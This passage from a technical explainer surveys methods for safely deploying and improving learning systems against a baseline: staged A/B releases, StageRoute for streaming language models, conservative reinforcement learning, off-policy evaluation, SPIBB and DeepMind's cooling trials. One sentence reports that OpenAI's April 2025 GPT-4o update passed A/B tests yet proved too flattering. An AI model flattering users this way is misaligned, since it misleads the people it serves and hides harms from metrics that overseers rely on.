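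For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues simulated individual users from the group-level results of a six-stage release at LinkedIn. With a suitable budget, their algorithm produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by hand. The match shows that both schedules are plausible, but not that either was the best available.

Both release methods measure the baseline in the control group during the test, so its value doesn't have to be known beforehand. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes the baseline's average reward is known, and stops the test when the total reward falls behind what that average would have produced by a budget C. Suppose the company uses 0.80 as the baseline's rate and C is 30. If harder questions push both models down to 0.75, the test stops after about 600 requests, although the candidate is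 no worse than the baseline. Even a candidate that does average 0.80 has about a 45% chance of falling 30 answers behind by luck at some point in 10,000 requests. The paper studies how to divide traffic among several new versions when the test may end early. If all versions have equally variable rewards, it is best to give the leading version at least as large a share as it would get without a budget.

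### StageRoute and a stream of new language models

A service built on several language models must handle a continuous stream of new releases but can run only a few models at once. Li and Li (2025) designed StageRoute for this situation in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*. It divides the run into stages of equal length and admits new models only at the start of a stage, when it chooses which models to run based on the highest plausible quality and lowest plausible cost of each. During the stage, it assigns each request to a running model at random, weighted by each model's share of requests, and recalculates the shares after every request.

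StageRoute maximises total expected quality, subject to a budget for average cost per request and a cap on each model's share of requests. Li and Li measure regret against an oracle that knows every model's average quality and cost. They prove that regret over T requests is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, if there are about T^(1/3) stages and enough models can run at once. For a million requests, that means 100 stages of 10,000 requests each. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case, because the best model keeps changing and old information becomes outdated.

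A test of StageRoute used RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 queries with recorded answers, scores and costs for 11 language models. Five models were available at first, and another arrived every 5,000 queries. StageRoute tried each new model, soon settled on nearly the same models as the oracle, and had much lower regret than a greedy rule or a random choice of models. The recorded scores made this a fair test of the selection method, but it involved no live users who could be harmed.

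StageRoute sets no minimum quality based on the old model, so it doesn't protect users from a worse new one. It may also remove a reliable model for a whole stage to make room for an unknown one. With the wide confidence margins that the theorem requires, an untested model starts with the highest possible quality estimate. Suppose the old model averages 0.8 and the margin parameter γ is 16, about the size that the theorem suggests for the RouterBench test. A new model that averages 0.5 would then need about 550 requests before its upper estimate fell below 0.8, and users would get about 165 fewer acceptable answers than the old model would have given. In the experiments, Li and Li set γ to 0.1, which cuts exploration to a few requests but is far below what the proof requires.

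A company could use the cap on each model's share as a safeguard by setting it at 1% for each new model and raising it in stages. Li and Li use the cap only to manage capacity. They say that their framework does not reduce the language models' own risks, such as bias or misinformation, and that operators should add separate safety measures.

### Delayed, rare and unrecorded harms

All of these methods react only to harm that shows up during the test. In Uber's example schedule, the new version reaches everybody on the fifth day and the control group disappears. If wrong advice about a long-term medicine makes patients ill after two weeks, every user has had the new version for ten days by the time the first cases appear, and nobody is left on the old version for comparison. The company could wait two weeks between stages, which would stretch the release from four days to eight weeks, and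 keep a small control group afterwards. This may be reasonable for medical advice, though it would be far too slow for a routine software update.

A small trial, like a simulated deployment, can miss rare harms. If the candidate gives one user in 10,000 a dangerous answer, a trial with 1,520 users has only about a 14% chance of producing at least one such answer.

An average can hide harms that affect even a few users in a hundred. Lindon and colleagues give the example of the delay before a Netflix title starts to play. The mean delay may stay the same while more users wait an extremely long time. They therefore compare the whole distribution of delays, which lets developers detect harms this common at any point in it. With 10,000 users in each group, even the simpler version of the method, which checks the data only once, has a margin of about 1.5 percentage points per group, so the groups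 have to differ by about three points somewhere in the distribution.

Counting dangerous answers directly is more sensitive, but an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level still needs six of them to find a significant difference, even when the groups are the same size and every dangerous answer comes from the candidate. A test that stays valid however often the results are checked needs more. For harms as serious as an overdose, it makes more sense to stop the release and investigate after the first confirmed case.

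Harms that no metric records are the hardest to catch, because a larger trial doesn't help. Uber's example metrics are successful logins, orders and crashes. An assistant's might be ratings and return visits, but a user may give a high rating to an answer that confidently states the wrong dose. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in A/B tests and still turned out to be too flattering. The candidate can also harm people outside the treatment group. Li and colleagues assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results, but someone might post the candidate's bad advice on a forum where users of the old version read it. Results would then get worse in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

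The comparison also misses any fault the two versions share. If both give dangerous advice to one user in twenty, the difference is zero and the release goes ahead.

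## Exploration when actions have lasting effects

The methods so far assume that the answer to one request doesn't affect later ones. If the candidate answers a request badly, the harm is limited to that request, and the baseline can handle the next one as well as ever. But an action often changes the situation in which later actions take place.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn a policy for an MDP by acting in it, usually without knowing these probabilities at the start.

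Suppose a clinic sends the medicines assistant 100 questions a day. The MDP has two states, "under contract" and "cancelled". Under contract, the baseline gives 80 acceptable answers a day and the clinic stays. The candidate gives only 50, so the clinic cancels the same evening. From then on no questions arrive, so the reward is 0 every day whichever model is running. The cancelled state is irreversible, because no policy leads out of it.

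### Why a bandit budget fails

With α = 0.1, the conservative constraint requires 72 acceptable answers a day. Each baseline day therefore adds 8 to the budget, and Conservative UCB allows the candidate to run on day 10. The total at the end of that day is 770, above the minimum of 720, so the trial seems to have gone fine.

On day 11 the total is still 770, but the minimum is 792. The company has broken the constraint and can't repair it by returning to the baseline, because the baseline has no questions to answer. Waiting longer before the trial only postpones the failure. After a 90-day wait, the company breaks the constraint on the tenth day after the cancellation instead of the first.

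The bandit test counts only the reward of the trial, not the state in which the trial leaves the system. If the clinic always came back after 30 days, the company could save up for the worst case, because the 30 empty days would use up 2,160 answers, which the baseline saves in 270 days. No amount of saving would be enough if the clinic never came back.

### What to compare with the baseline

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* was the first analysis of the conservative constraint in MDPs. Much of the paper is about how to define the constraint, because the obvious definitions don't work.

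One option is to compare policies by their gain, the average reward per step that each would earn if it ran forever. But a policy with a high gain may start in a bad state and earn very little for a long time, so an algorithm could satisfy a constraint on gain and still do badly in practice.

A constraint is too strict if it compares the rewards actually received with those the baseline would have received, run by run. Suppose the best possible policy answers 90% of questions acceptably, the baseline answers 80%, and luck affects the two runs independently. The probability that the best policy gets the first question wrong and the baseline gets it right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so even the best policy can break the constraint on the first question. Allowing for luck would require slack that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the constraint would keep getting looser.

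Averaging over luck on both sides would solve this in principle. But the left side would then average over everything the algorithm might have done if its data had come out differently, and the company sees only one run. The company could estimate the MDP and simulate the algorithm in it, but the error would grow with the number of steps.

The constraint that the paper adopts takes the policies the algorithm actually chose, π₁ to πₜ, as given and averages only over what could have happened under them:

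E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π₁, …, πₜ] ≥ (1 − α) × E[r₁ + … + rₜ | baseline], for every t

Both sides start from the same state. The algorithm can check this with its own data, and this is guaranteed to hold at every step with high probability.

This is weaker than a company may think. Suppose a day with the candidate has a 1% chance of making the clinic leave for a month, and the clinic does leave. The constraint counts only about 1% of the lost answers, so the company can satisfy it even while it has no client.

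### How the algorithm decides what it can afford

The algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety check to an existing one called UCRL2. UCRL2 keeps confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any MDP that fits these intervals and runs that policy for a stretch of steps called an episode. CUCRL2 computes the same policy but runs it only if it passes the safety check. Otherwise, it runs the baseline for the episode.

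The check needs a lower estimate of what each policy earns, including the effect of the state in which it starts. Over t steps, a policy with gain g has an expected reward of at least t × g minus its span, which is the largest difference that the starting state can make in the long run. CUCRL2 computes the lowest plausible gain g⁻ and the corresponding span for each policy it has run. Leaving out a small computing error, it runs the new policy if

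Σ [T × (g⁻ − (1 − α)g₀) − span] − span₀ − (T′ + 1) × shortfall ≥ 0

The sum covers past episodes, each of length T, and g₀ and span₀ belong to the baseline. The shortfall is the amount by which the new policy's lowest plausible gain is below (1 − α)g₀, or zero if it isn't below. UCRL2 doesn't know in advance how long an episode will last, so CUCRL2 caps each one at one step more than the previous episode, which had length T′. (The printed condition omits the factor 1 − α for past episodes. Baseline episodes would then never build up a budget, and the paper's own proof includes the factor.)

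In the paper's simulated warehouse, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 per month and a span of 0.651. With α = 0.1, each month on the baseline saves 0.0565, so the span deduction for a single baseline episode uses up almost twelve months of savings. If a new policy might earn only 0.3 per month and the last episode took 99 months, the next episode could last 100 months and fall 20.85 short. Covering that shortfall would take about 370 baseline months, not counting the span deductions.

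The paper assumes that the company knows the baseline's gain and span from its records. If it doesn't, CUCRL2 uses the lowest plausible value for what the baseline has earned and the highest plausible value for what it would have earned. This counts the uncertainty about the baseline twice, which Wu and colleagues avoid in the bandit case, and the paper acknowledges that it is very pessimistic.

### A guarantee that rules out irreversible states

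CUCRL2's regret after T steps is of order √T, the same as UCRL2's, so the constraint doesn't stop the algorithm from learning. But it hurts performance more than in bandits. The bound on the number of baseline steps also grows with √T, partly because the proof covers random variation in the transitions over the whole run. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the warehouse is more than three million baseline months, while the simulation lasts 70,000 months.

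A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the MDP is ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. A cancelled contract that nobody can renew violates this assumption, so the theorem covers lasting effects but not permanent ones. UCRL2 by itself only requires that, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. CUCRL2 needs the stronger assumption because it has to compute a lower bound on the reward its past policies earned, and that bound depends on the longest expected time any policy could take to get from one state to another. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid this assumption.

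The problem is easier if the system restarts in the same state after a fixed number of steps, as an assistant does with each new conversation. Damage then ends with the conversation, the check is much like the one for bandits, and the number of baseline conversations grows only logarithmically. But this requires the restart to undo the effects of earlier actions, and a new conversation doesn't undo an overdose or reopen a closed clinic.

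In the simulation, a manager decides each month how many items to order for a warehouse that holds six. The best policy has a gain of 0.603, so the baseline earns about 94% of what is possible. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2's regret grew as fast as the baseline's at first and later behaved like UCRL2's. This change came sooner when α was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while UCRL2 broke it a significant part of the time, especially when α was small. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-estimates all past policies with the newest data, which helps in practice but invalidates the regret proof. Mistakes are also soon corrected in this setting, because customers buy the surplus and the manager can refill empty shelves the next month.

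### The lowest possible price

Yang and colleagues later proved the first lower bounds on regret for conservative reinforcement learning. They consider T episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. The baseline earns V₀ per episode on average, and the best policy earns Δ₀ more. If T is large enough, every algorithm that meets the conservative constraint has, in some MDP, regret of at least the order of the larger of

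√(H³SAT) and H³SAΔ₀/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

As in the bandit version, only the second expression comes from the constraint, and it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Suppose a conversation has ten questions, ten possible states and five types of reply, so H³SA is 50,000. The baseline gives 8 acceptable answers per conversation and the best policy gives 9. Leaving out constants, the second expression is about 35,000 for α = 0.1, which equals the loss from serving only the baseline for 35,000 conversations. For α = 0.01, it is about 579,000. Over a million conversations, the first expression is about 224,000, so the constraint determines the bound only when α = 0.01.

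The proof shows that the algorithm must run a minimum number of baseline episodes. Each one loses Δ₀ compared with the best policy, so running many of them loses a lot of reward. If the algorithm runs only a few, it has to learn from the other episodes, and any algorithm learning in an unknown MDP loses reward at first. Only baseline episodes can build up the reserve to cover those early losses, and each adds αV₀.

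For systems that restart, the method in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* has a constraint term about S × H² times the lower bound, or a thousand times in this example. Yang and colleagues' own algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies a per-round constraint to whole episodes, such as a robot's attempts at walking. Its algorithm, StepMix, can't use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a risky one, so it blends the baseline with an optimistic policy. At each step, it takes the optimistic policy's action with some probability and the baseline's otherwise. It chooses the blend so that the lowest plausible reward for the episode stays above the limit.

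The blend needs its own safety estimate, because small probabilities add up over an episode. With w = 0.05 and ten steps, the system takes at least one of the optimistic policy's actions in 40% of episodes, and one such action may do lasting harm.

If κ is the reward that the algorithm may give up per episode, StepMix's constraint term is H³SAΔ₀/κ², compared with H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) in the lower bound. The paper describes the difference as a small constant factor. For the assistant, that is fair when κ is 0.8, where the factor is 2.25, but the factor rises to 13.5 when κ is 0.08. The lower bound also assumes the looser constraint on total reward, so some of this gap may be unavoidable when every episode must be protected.

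### Asking whether the baseline can still recover

CUCRL2 fixes its policy for a whole episode. SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026), instead checks before every action whether the baseline could still take over afterwards without too much harm.

The baseline is a "prior policy" that is safe but not very good. The company may have trained it in a simulator or on old records. SOOPER keeps reward and loss separate, so a high reward can't offset harm. It requires the expected total loss in each episode to be at most d. Losses are discounted by a factor γ per step, so later ones count slightly less.

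SOOPER also learns a model of how the system responds to actions. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and gives a margin of error. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true response lies within these margins for all states and actions throughout learning.

At step t, the new policy proposes an action, and SOOPER allows it if

loss so far + γᵗ × (estimated loss from taking this action and then following the prior policy) < d

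If the sum reaches d, the prior policy acts instead. SOOPER repeats the check at the next step, so the new policy can get control back. The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every predicted step. Adding this penalty is easier to compute than searching all plausible models for the worst one.

Suppose a small race car has a limit of 2 on its total loss and has already used 0.5. It could take a shortcut between two obstacles. The model predicts a further loss of 1 if the car enters the shortcut and the prior policy then takes over, and the model's uncertainty adds 0.8. Without discounting, the total is 2.3, which is over the limit, so the prior policy drives the long way round. After the car drives more laps nearby, the uncertainty adds only 0.2, so the total falls to 1.7 and the car may take the shortcut.

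This check addresses the clinic's problem because it assigns a high estimated loss to an action that leads to a state from which the prior policy can't recover, even if the action itself looks harmless. But the loss has to include the relevant harm, and the model has to predict that the action leads to such a state, or at least be uncertain whether it does.

### How SOOPER finds something better

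SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where crashes are harmless. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would trigger a switch to the prior policy. The new policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would get from that point. It therefore learns to keep control when it can do better than that estimate, and otherwise to let the prior policy take over.

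Training also includes a bonus for visiting states and actions the model is uncertain about. Better data about them can reveal higher rewards and show that more policies are safe. Many earlier methods pursued these two aims separately. They first explored without regard to the task until they had a large enough set of safe policies, and they could perform arbitrarily poorly during that phase.

The regret proof divides SOOPER's shortfall against the best safe policy into two parts. One is the usual cost of learning a good policy inside the model. The other arises because even the best policy would sometimes fail the pessimistic check and have to give way to the prior. As the margins of error shrink, this happens less often. Both parts depend on how much uncertainty the system still meets, and with high probability the total over N episodes is at most of order

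Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the system's behaviour. Wendl and colleagues call this sublinear, which requires Γ to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N. For a million episodes the seventh root is about 7, so the bound may say little about runs of realistic length.

The safety and regret theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a fixed variance.
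- The system's response, the reward and the loss all change smoothly with the state and action, and the operator knows limits on how fast.
- The system's response belongs to a class of functions whose complexity has a known limit.
- The prior policy is safe. It keeps within the loss limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from every state its expected loss is no higher than that of the best safe policy, with probability at least 1 − δ.
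- The learned model is calibrated in every episode.

Experience with a baseline only partly supports the fourth assumption, about the prior policy's safety, because the records cover the states that the baseline normally visits. A cautious driving policy may have a perfect record and still be unable to recover from a skid, since it has never been in one. Safety also depends on the fifth assumption, because a model that makes a wrong prediction about the shortcut with high confidence will allow the car to enter it, however good the prior policy is.

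The guarantee covers only the expected loss of an episode, and the theorems assume that each episode ends with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and stricter limits on particular states as open problems. SOOPER can avoid irreversible states that its model predicts, but the theory doesn't cover a system that can't be reset.

### Tests in simulation and on a real car

The researchers first trained prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from that of the test environment, since a simulator always differs from reality. On five such tasks, with five runs each, SOOPER stayed within the loss limit throughout learning. It earned at least about as much as every competing method that also stayed within the limit. Two of the three competitors have no safety guarantee during learning, so the third, SAILR, which also has a backup policy, is the more demanding comparison.

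SOOPER also stayed within its limit in a balancing task where its only input was three small greyscale images at a time, and in a navigation task where the prior policy came from two million recorded steps.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator based on textbook physics. By the end of training, SOOPER's reward was roughly twice the prior policy's, and the average loss over five runs stayed below the limit throughout training.

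In all these tests, SOOPER used a group of neural networks and treated the disagreement between their predictions as the margin of error. Nobody has proved that such margins are calibrated. The results are good evidence that the hand-back rule works on physical systems with fast feedback and a clear measure of harm. The tests don't cover anything like a language model giving advice to people, whose reactions are much harder to predict than a car's.

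### The cooling trials

Engineers used the same basic arrangement, a learning controller with an older one in reserve, before these theorems existed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tried it on the cooling plants of two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The baseline in both was Trane's hand-written rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing its settings.

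The new controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings every five minutes. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that met all 59 rules about permitted settings. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements such as water temperatures. BCOOLER discarded combinations that might push a measurement past its limit, allowing for disagreement between the networks. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, giving combinations a bonus for uncertainty instead.

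The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. A building that one controller has chilled is easier for the next one to keep cool, so the researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch from the comparison. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

The rules were used by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted combination. Either side could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and a person at Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. Neither automatic trigger depended on energy use, so a person would have had to notice if BCOOLER had kept everybody comfortable while wasting electricity.

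BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules did at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the rules did. Both sometimes broke them because some of the limits were too tight.

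The researchers avoided the longest-lasting effects instead of training the system to handle them. BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Chillers had to stay on or off for at least two hours, so the researchers used hand-written rules to set how many ran. The order in which chillers took turns affected the plant for weeks, and the researchers left that decision out entirely.

One of the trials ran from July to the start of November 2021, and there is little sign that the method has spread since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) still describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. BCOOLER grew out of a system for Google's own data centres, but the survey does not count that system as reinforcement learning because no public primary source has confirmed that it is.

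As with the assistant's fixed level of detail, the baseline's records contained little information about other settings. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but it nearly always chose the same settings in the same conditions. Networks trained on these data learned to predict energy use from the weather and the demand, and ignored the settings. To learn how the water pumps affected energy use, the researchers had to train only on BCOOLER's data.

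## Improving on a baseline from its own records

Trane's cooling rules left poor records because their settings hardly varied. The records are much better when a baseline varies its actions at random, with known probabilities. A company can use such records to train a candidate and to estimate how well it would do before it answers any requests (off-policy evaluation).

### Reweighting the records

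Suppose the medicines assistant's baseline answers directly in 90% of its replies and first asks which other medicines the user takes in the other 10%. A candidate would ask first in 50% of its replies. The company has logged 1,000 of the baseline's replies. The baseline asked first in 100 of them, and 89 of those were acceptable. It answered directly in the other 900, and 711 of those were acceptable.

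Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by the likelihood ratio:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (candidate's probability / baseline's probability) × reward

Each reply that asked first counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each direct answer counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The estimate for the candidate is (89 × 5 + 711 × 0.56)/1,000, or about 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the baseline.

The estimate is correct on average if the baseline sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) calls this condition common support. The baseline with a fixed level of detail fails this condition for any candidate that uses a different level.

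Even with common support, the estimate is much noisier than a live trial, because it depends heavily on the 100 replies that each count five times. Its 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, while 1,000 live answers from the candidate would give a margin of 2.3 points. Matching that precision would take about 13,000 logged replies.

Rare actions make this far worse. If the baseline asks first only once in 1,000 replies, each such reply counts 500 times. The company then has a 37% chance of finding none in its records, in which case its estimate of the candidate's success rate is about 0.40. One acceptable reply that asks first raises the estimate to about 0.90, and two raise it to 1.40, which is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1.

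A less predictable baseline would make the estimate more precise. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the baseline's probabilities greatly affect the quality of the estimate when data is limited. If the baseline asked first 30% of the time, the margin for 1,000 replies would shrink from 8 points to 3.5. Developers can also cap the weights, which reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it. Neither remedy helps if the recorded probabilities are wrong. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem among the main difficulties, along with high variance. If the log gives a probability of 5% for an action that the baseline takes 10% of the time, every record of that action counts twice as much as it should.

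### Whole replies from a language model

The likelihood ratio of a language model's reply is the product of the ratios of its tokens. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the reply's ratio grows exponentially with the reply's length. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the ratio between a model's distributions of first and second attempts at competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token, a factor of about 1.14, and 142 per reply, a factor of more than 10⁶¹. A single reply with such a large weight would outweigh all the other records combined.

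The company can avoid this by treating only a few broad decisions as actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health coach, counting only the choice of tool and the style of the reply as actions. The weights were capped at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. But the logs covered only 23 sessions, and the researchers had to estimate the baseline's probabilities. They also evaluated only single turns and did not claim to know a policy's value over a long conversation.

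### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use importance weighting to decide when a new search engine ranking policy may replace the one in production. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) works as follows:

1. The production policy serves all users. The algorithm logs each query, the ranking shown, its probability and the user's clicks.
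2. After each round, the algorithm uses the weighted clicks to improve a new policy, which no user sees yet.
3. It estimates the average reward of both policies from the log, with a margin of error for each.
4. If the lower end of the new policy's interval reaches the upper end of the production policy's interval, the new policy takes over. It then becomes the one that the next policy has to beat.

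Offline training alone can't try actions that the baseline never takes. When SEA replaces the old policy with a new one, users see rankings that the old policy rarely or never showed, and the log then includes their clicks on those rankings.

For t records, the margin is

√(2V × log(2/δ)/t) + 7b × log(2/δ)/(3(t − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted rewards and b is the largest reward divided by the smallest logged probability. In the medicines example, b is 10. With δ = 0.05, and estimates that match the true rates of 0.84 and 0.80, the candidate would take over after about 21,000 requests. Users would have lost about 850 acceptable answers by then, compared with switching at once. This is the price of not exposing anybody to the candidate while its quality is in doubt.

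Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% in their experiments. The theorem covers one check, but SEA checks after every round, and repeated checks raise the risk of a mistake, as in A/B tests. The proof also uses a confidence bound for policies fixed in advance, while SEA trains and evaluates each new policy on the same records. Both problems weaken the guarantee, although the researchers saw no bad deployment in many repetitions.

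The tests of SEA used three collections of search results with simulated users, and ran for up to ten million queries. The baseline had learned from 0.1% of the training data. Each ranking scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores when relevant documents were near the top. When clicks were reliable, or favoured the top of the list in a known way, SEA always did at least as well as the baseline and ended with rankings about as good as those of a method that experimented on users from the start.

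When clicks were nearly random, with users clicking on 40% of the least relevant documents they looked at and 60% of the most relevant, SEA never deployed a new model on any of the three collections. This avoided a loss on one collection, where the unconstrained method, which experimented from the start, was about 3,200 points behind the baseline after 100,000 queries. On the other two, SEA missed improvements that the unconstrained method achieved, raising the average score from 0.32 to 0.40 on one and from 0.69 to 0.72 on the other.

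In these cases, the algorithm probably failed to improve on the baseline because it couldn't learn a better ranking from such noisy records, not because of the margins of error. Jagerman and colleagues also ran a version without margins, which switches as soon as the new policy's estimate is higher, and it didn't improve on the baseline either. That version never did worse than the baseline in any test and often improved faster than SEA, so the experiments don't show that the margins prevented any harm. The researchers also gave SEA the exact probability that a simulated user would look at each position in the list, which a real search engine has to estimate.

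### Copying the baseline where the records are thin

In a Markov decision process, the weights multiply over the steps. If the candidate is five times as likely as the baseline to take each of ten logged actions, the record gets a weight of almost ten million. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid these weights. Their method, SPIBB, trains a new policy from a fixed set of the baseline's records, without any live exploration:

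1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state.
2. It builds an estimated model of the environment from the average rewards and the observed frequencies of the next states.
3. Where an action's count in a state is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with exactly the baseline's probability.
4. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. SPIBB recomputes the values and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

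Suppose a user has asked the medicines assistant about mixing two medicines, and the value of a reply is the chance that the conversation ends well. With a threshold of 100, SPIBB changes the baseline like this:

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a pharmacist | 600 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer in detail | 350 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0 |
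| Ask for the dose first | 50 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Asking for the dose has the highest estimated value, but it has only 50 records, so its probability stays at 0.05. The remaining 0.95 goes to detailed answers. The estimated value of the state rises from 0.747 to 0.807, while an unconstrained learner would estimate it at 0.94.

SPIBB is probably too cautious here, because 47 good endings in 50 records put the true value between about 0.84 and 0.98. But an unconstrained learner would also switch completely to an action with only two records if both had ended well. A large set of records often includes many actions with so few records, and some look excellent by luck.

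A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If asking for the dose had looked like the worst choice, this variant would have cut its probability to 0, while the original would have kept it at 0.05. The variant did better in most of the experiments, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

### What the bound requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

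ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and V is the largest possible total reward. The estimated improvement is the difference in performance between the new policy and the baseline in the estimated model. A higher threshold N makes the first term smaller, but it makes the new policy copy the baseline more often, which leaves less room for improvement. The proof assumes that the records come from running the baseline.

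Their first experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require raising N to about 33 million records for each action in each state. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, likewise found that the bounds of the provably safe methods become useful only with huge amounts of data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce this requirement by using structure in the problem. For now, only experiments can support the use of SPIBB at practical thresholds.

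### From grids to a simulated helicopter

On the grid, a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records and used every method to train a policy on each set. They then measured the average score of all the policies and the average of the worst 1%.

Unconstrained learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This sometimes happened even with large sets of records, because the baseline took some moves so rarely. The worst 1% of SPIBB's results stayed at or above the baseline, except for a slight shortfall with low thresholds and only ten recorded runs. A competing method that penalises rarely tried actions had an excellent average but produced some disastrous policies from small sets. It also needed careful tuning, since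 it worked well at a penalty setting of 0.003 but behaved like unconstrained learning at 0.002 and ignored the goal at 0.004.

They also tested the methods on randomly generated problems with baselines of different quality, counting a method as "safe" if it allowed at most a small loss, as the bound does. When the baseline was only a little better than random, unconstrained learning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small sets of records. When the baseline had closed 90% of the gap between random and optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the company already has a good baseline.

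In the neural version, a simulated helicopter had to fly towards a corner of a region by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. Its position and speed never repeated exactly, so SPIBB counted similar states and gave closer ones more weight. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary neural learner did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of policies got the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average for thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% for thresholds of 8 or more.

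The theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts. They worked here because a helicopter behaves much the same at two nearby positions. Questions about medicines are harder to group. "Can I take this with milk?" and "Can I take this with alcohol?" differ by one word, but records of good answers to the first are little help in answering the second.

### Small changes to uncertain actions

SPIBB treats an action with 99 records as unknown and one with 100 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

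Σ (margin of error for the action) × |new probability − baseline's probability| ≤ ε

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. In the example, the margins could be 0.12 for referring the user, 0.16 for answering in detail and 0.42 for asking about the dose. With ε = 0.2, soft SPIBB can move a probability of 0.37 from referring the user to asking about the dose, because 0.37 × (0.12 + 0.42) ≈ 0.2. This raises the probability of asking about the dose from 0.05 to 0.42, and the estimated value of the state is 0.836, compared with 0.807 under SPIBB.

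In experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues, the faster of their two algorithms beat SPIBB on random problems and on the helicopter task, on average and in the worst cases. It performed slightly worse than the baseline only when the baseline was very strong and there were fewer than 20 recorded runs.

The theory is less solid. Their main bound needs an extra assumption that limits how much the margins of error can grow from one state to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that the claim of provable safety does not hold and developed corrected versions that are provably safe, but a different version without such a proof did best in their experiments. A company using these methods has to choose between better test results and a valid theorem that requires more data than it is likely to have.

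### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

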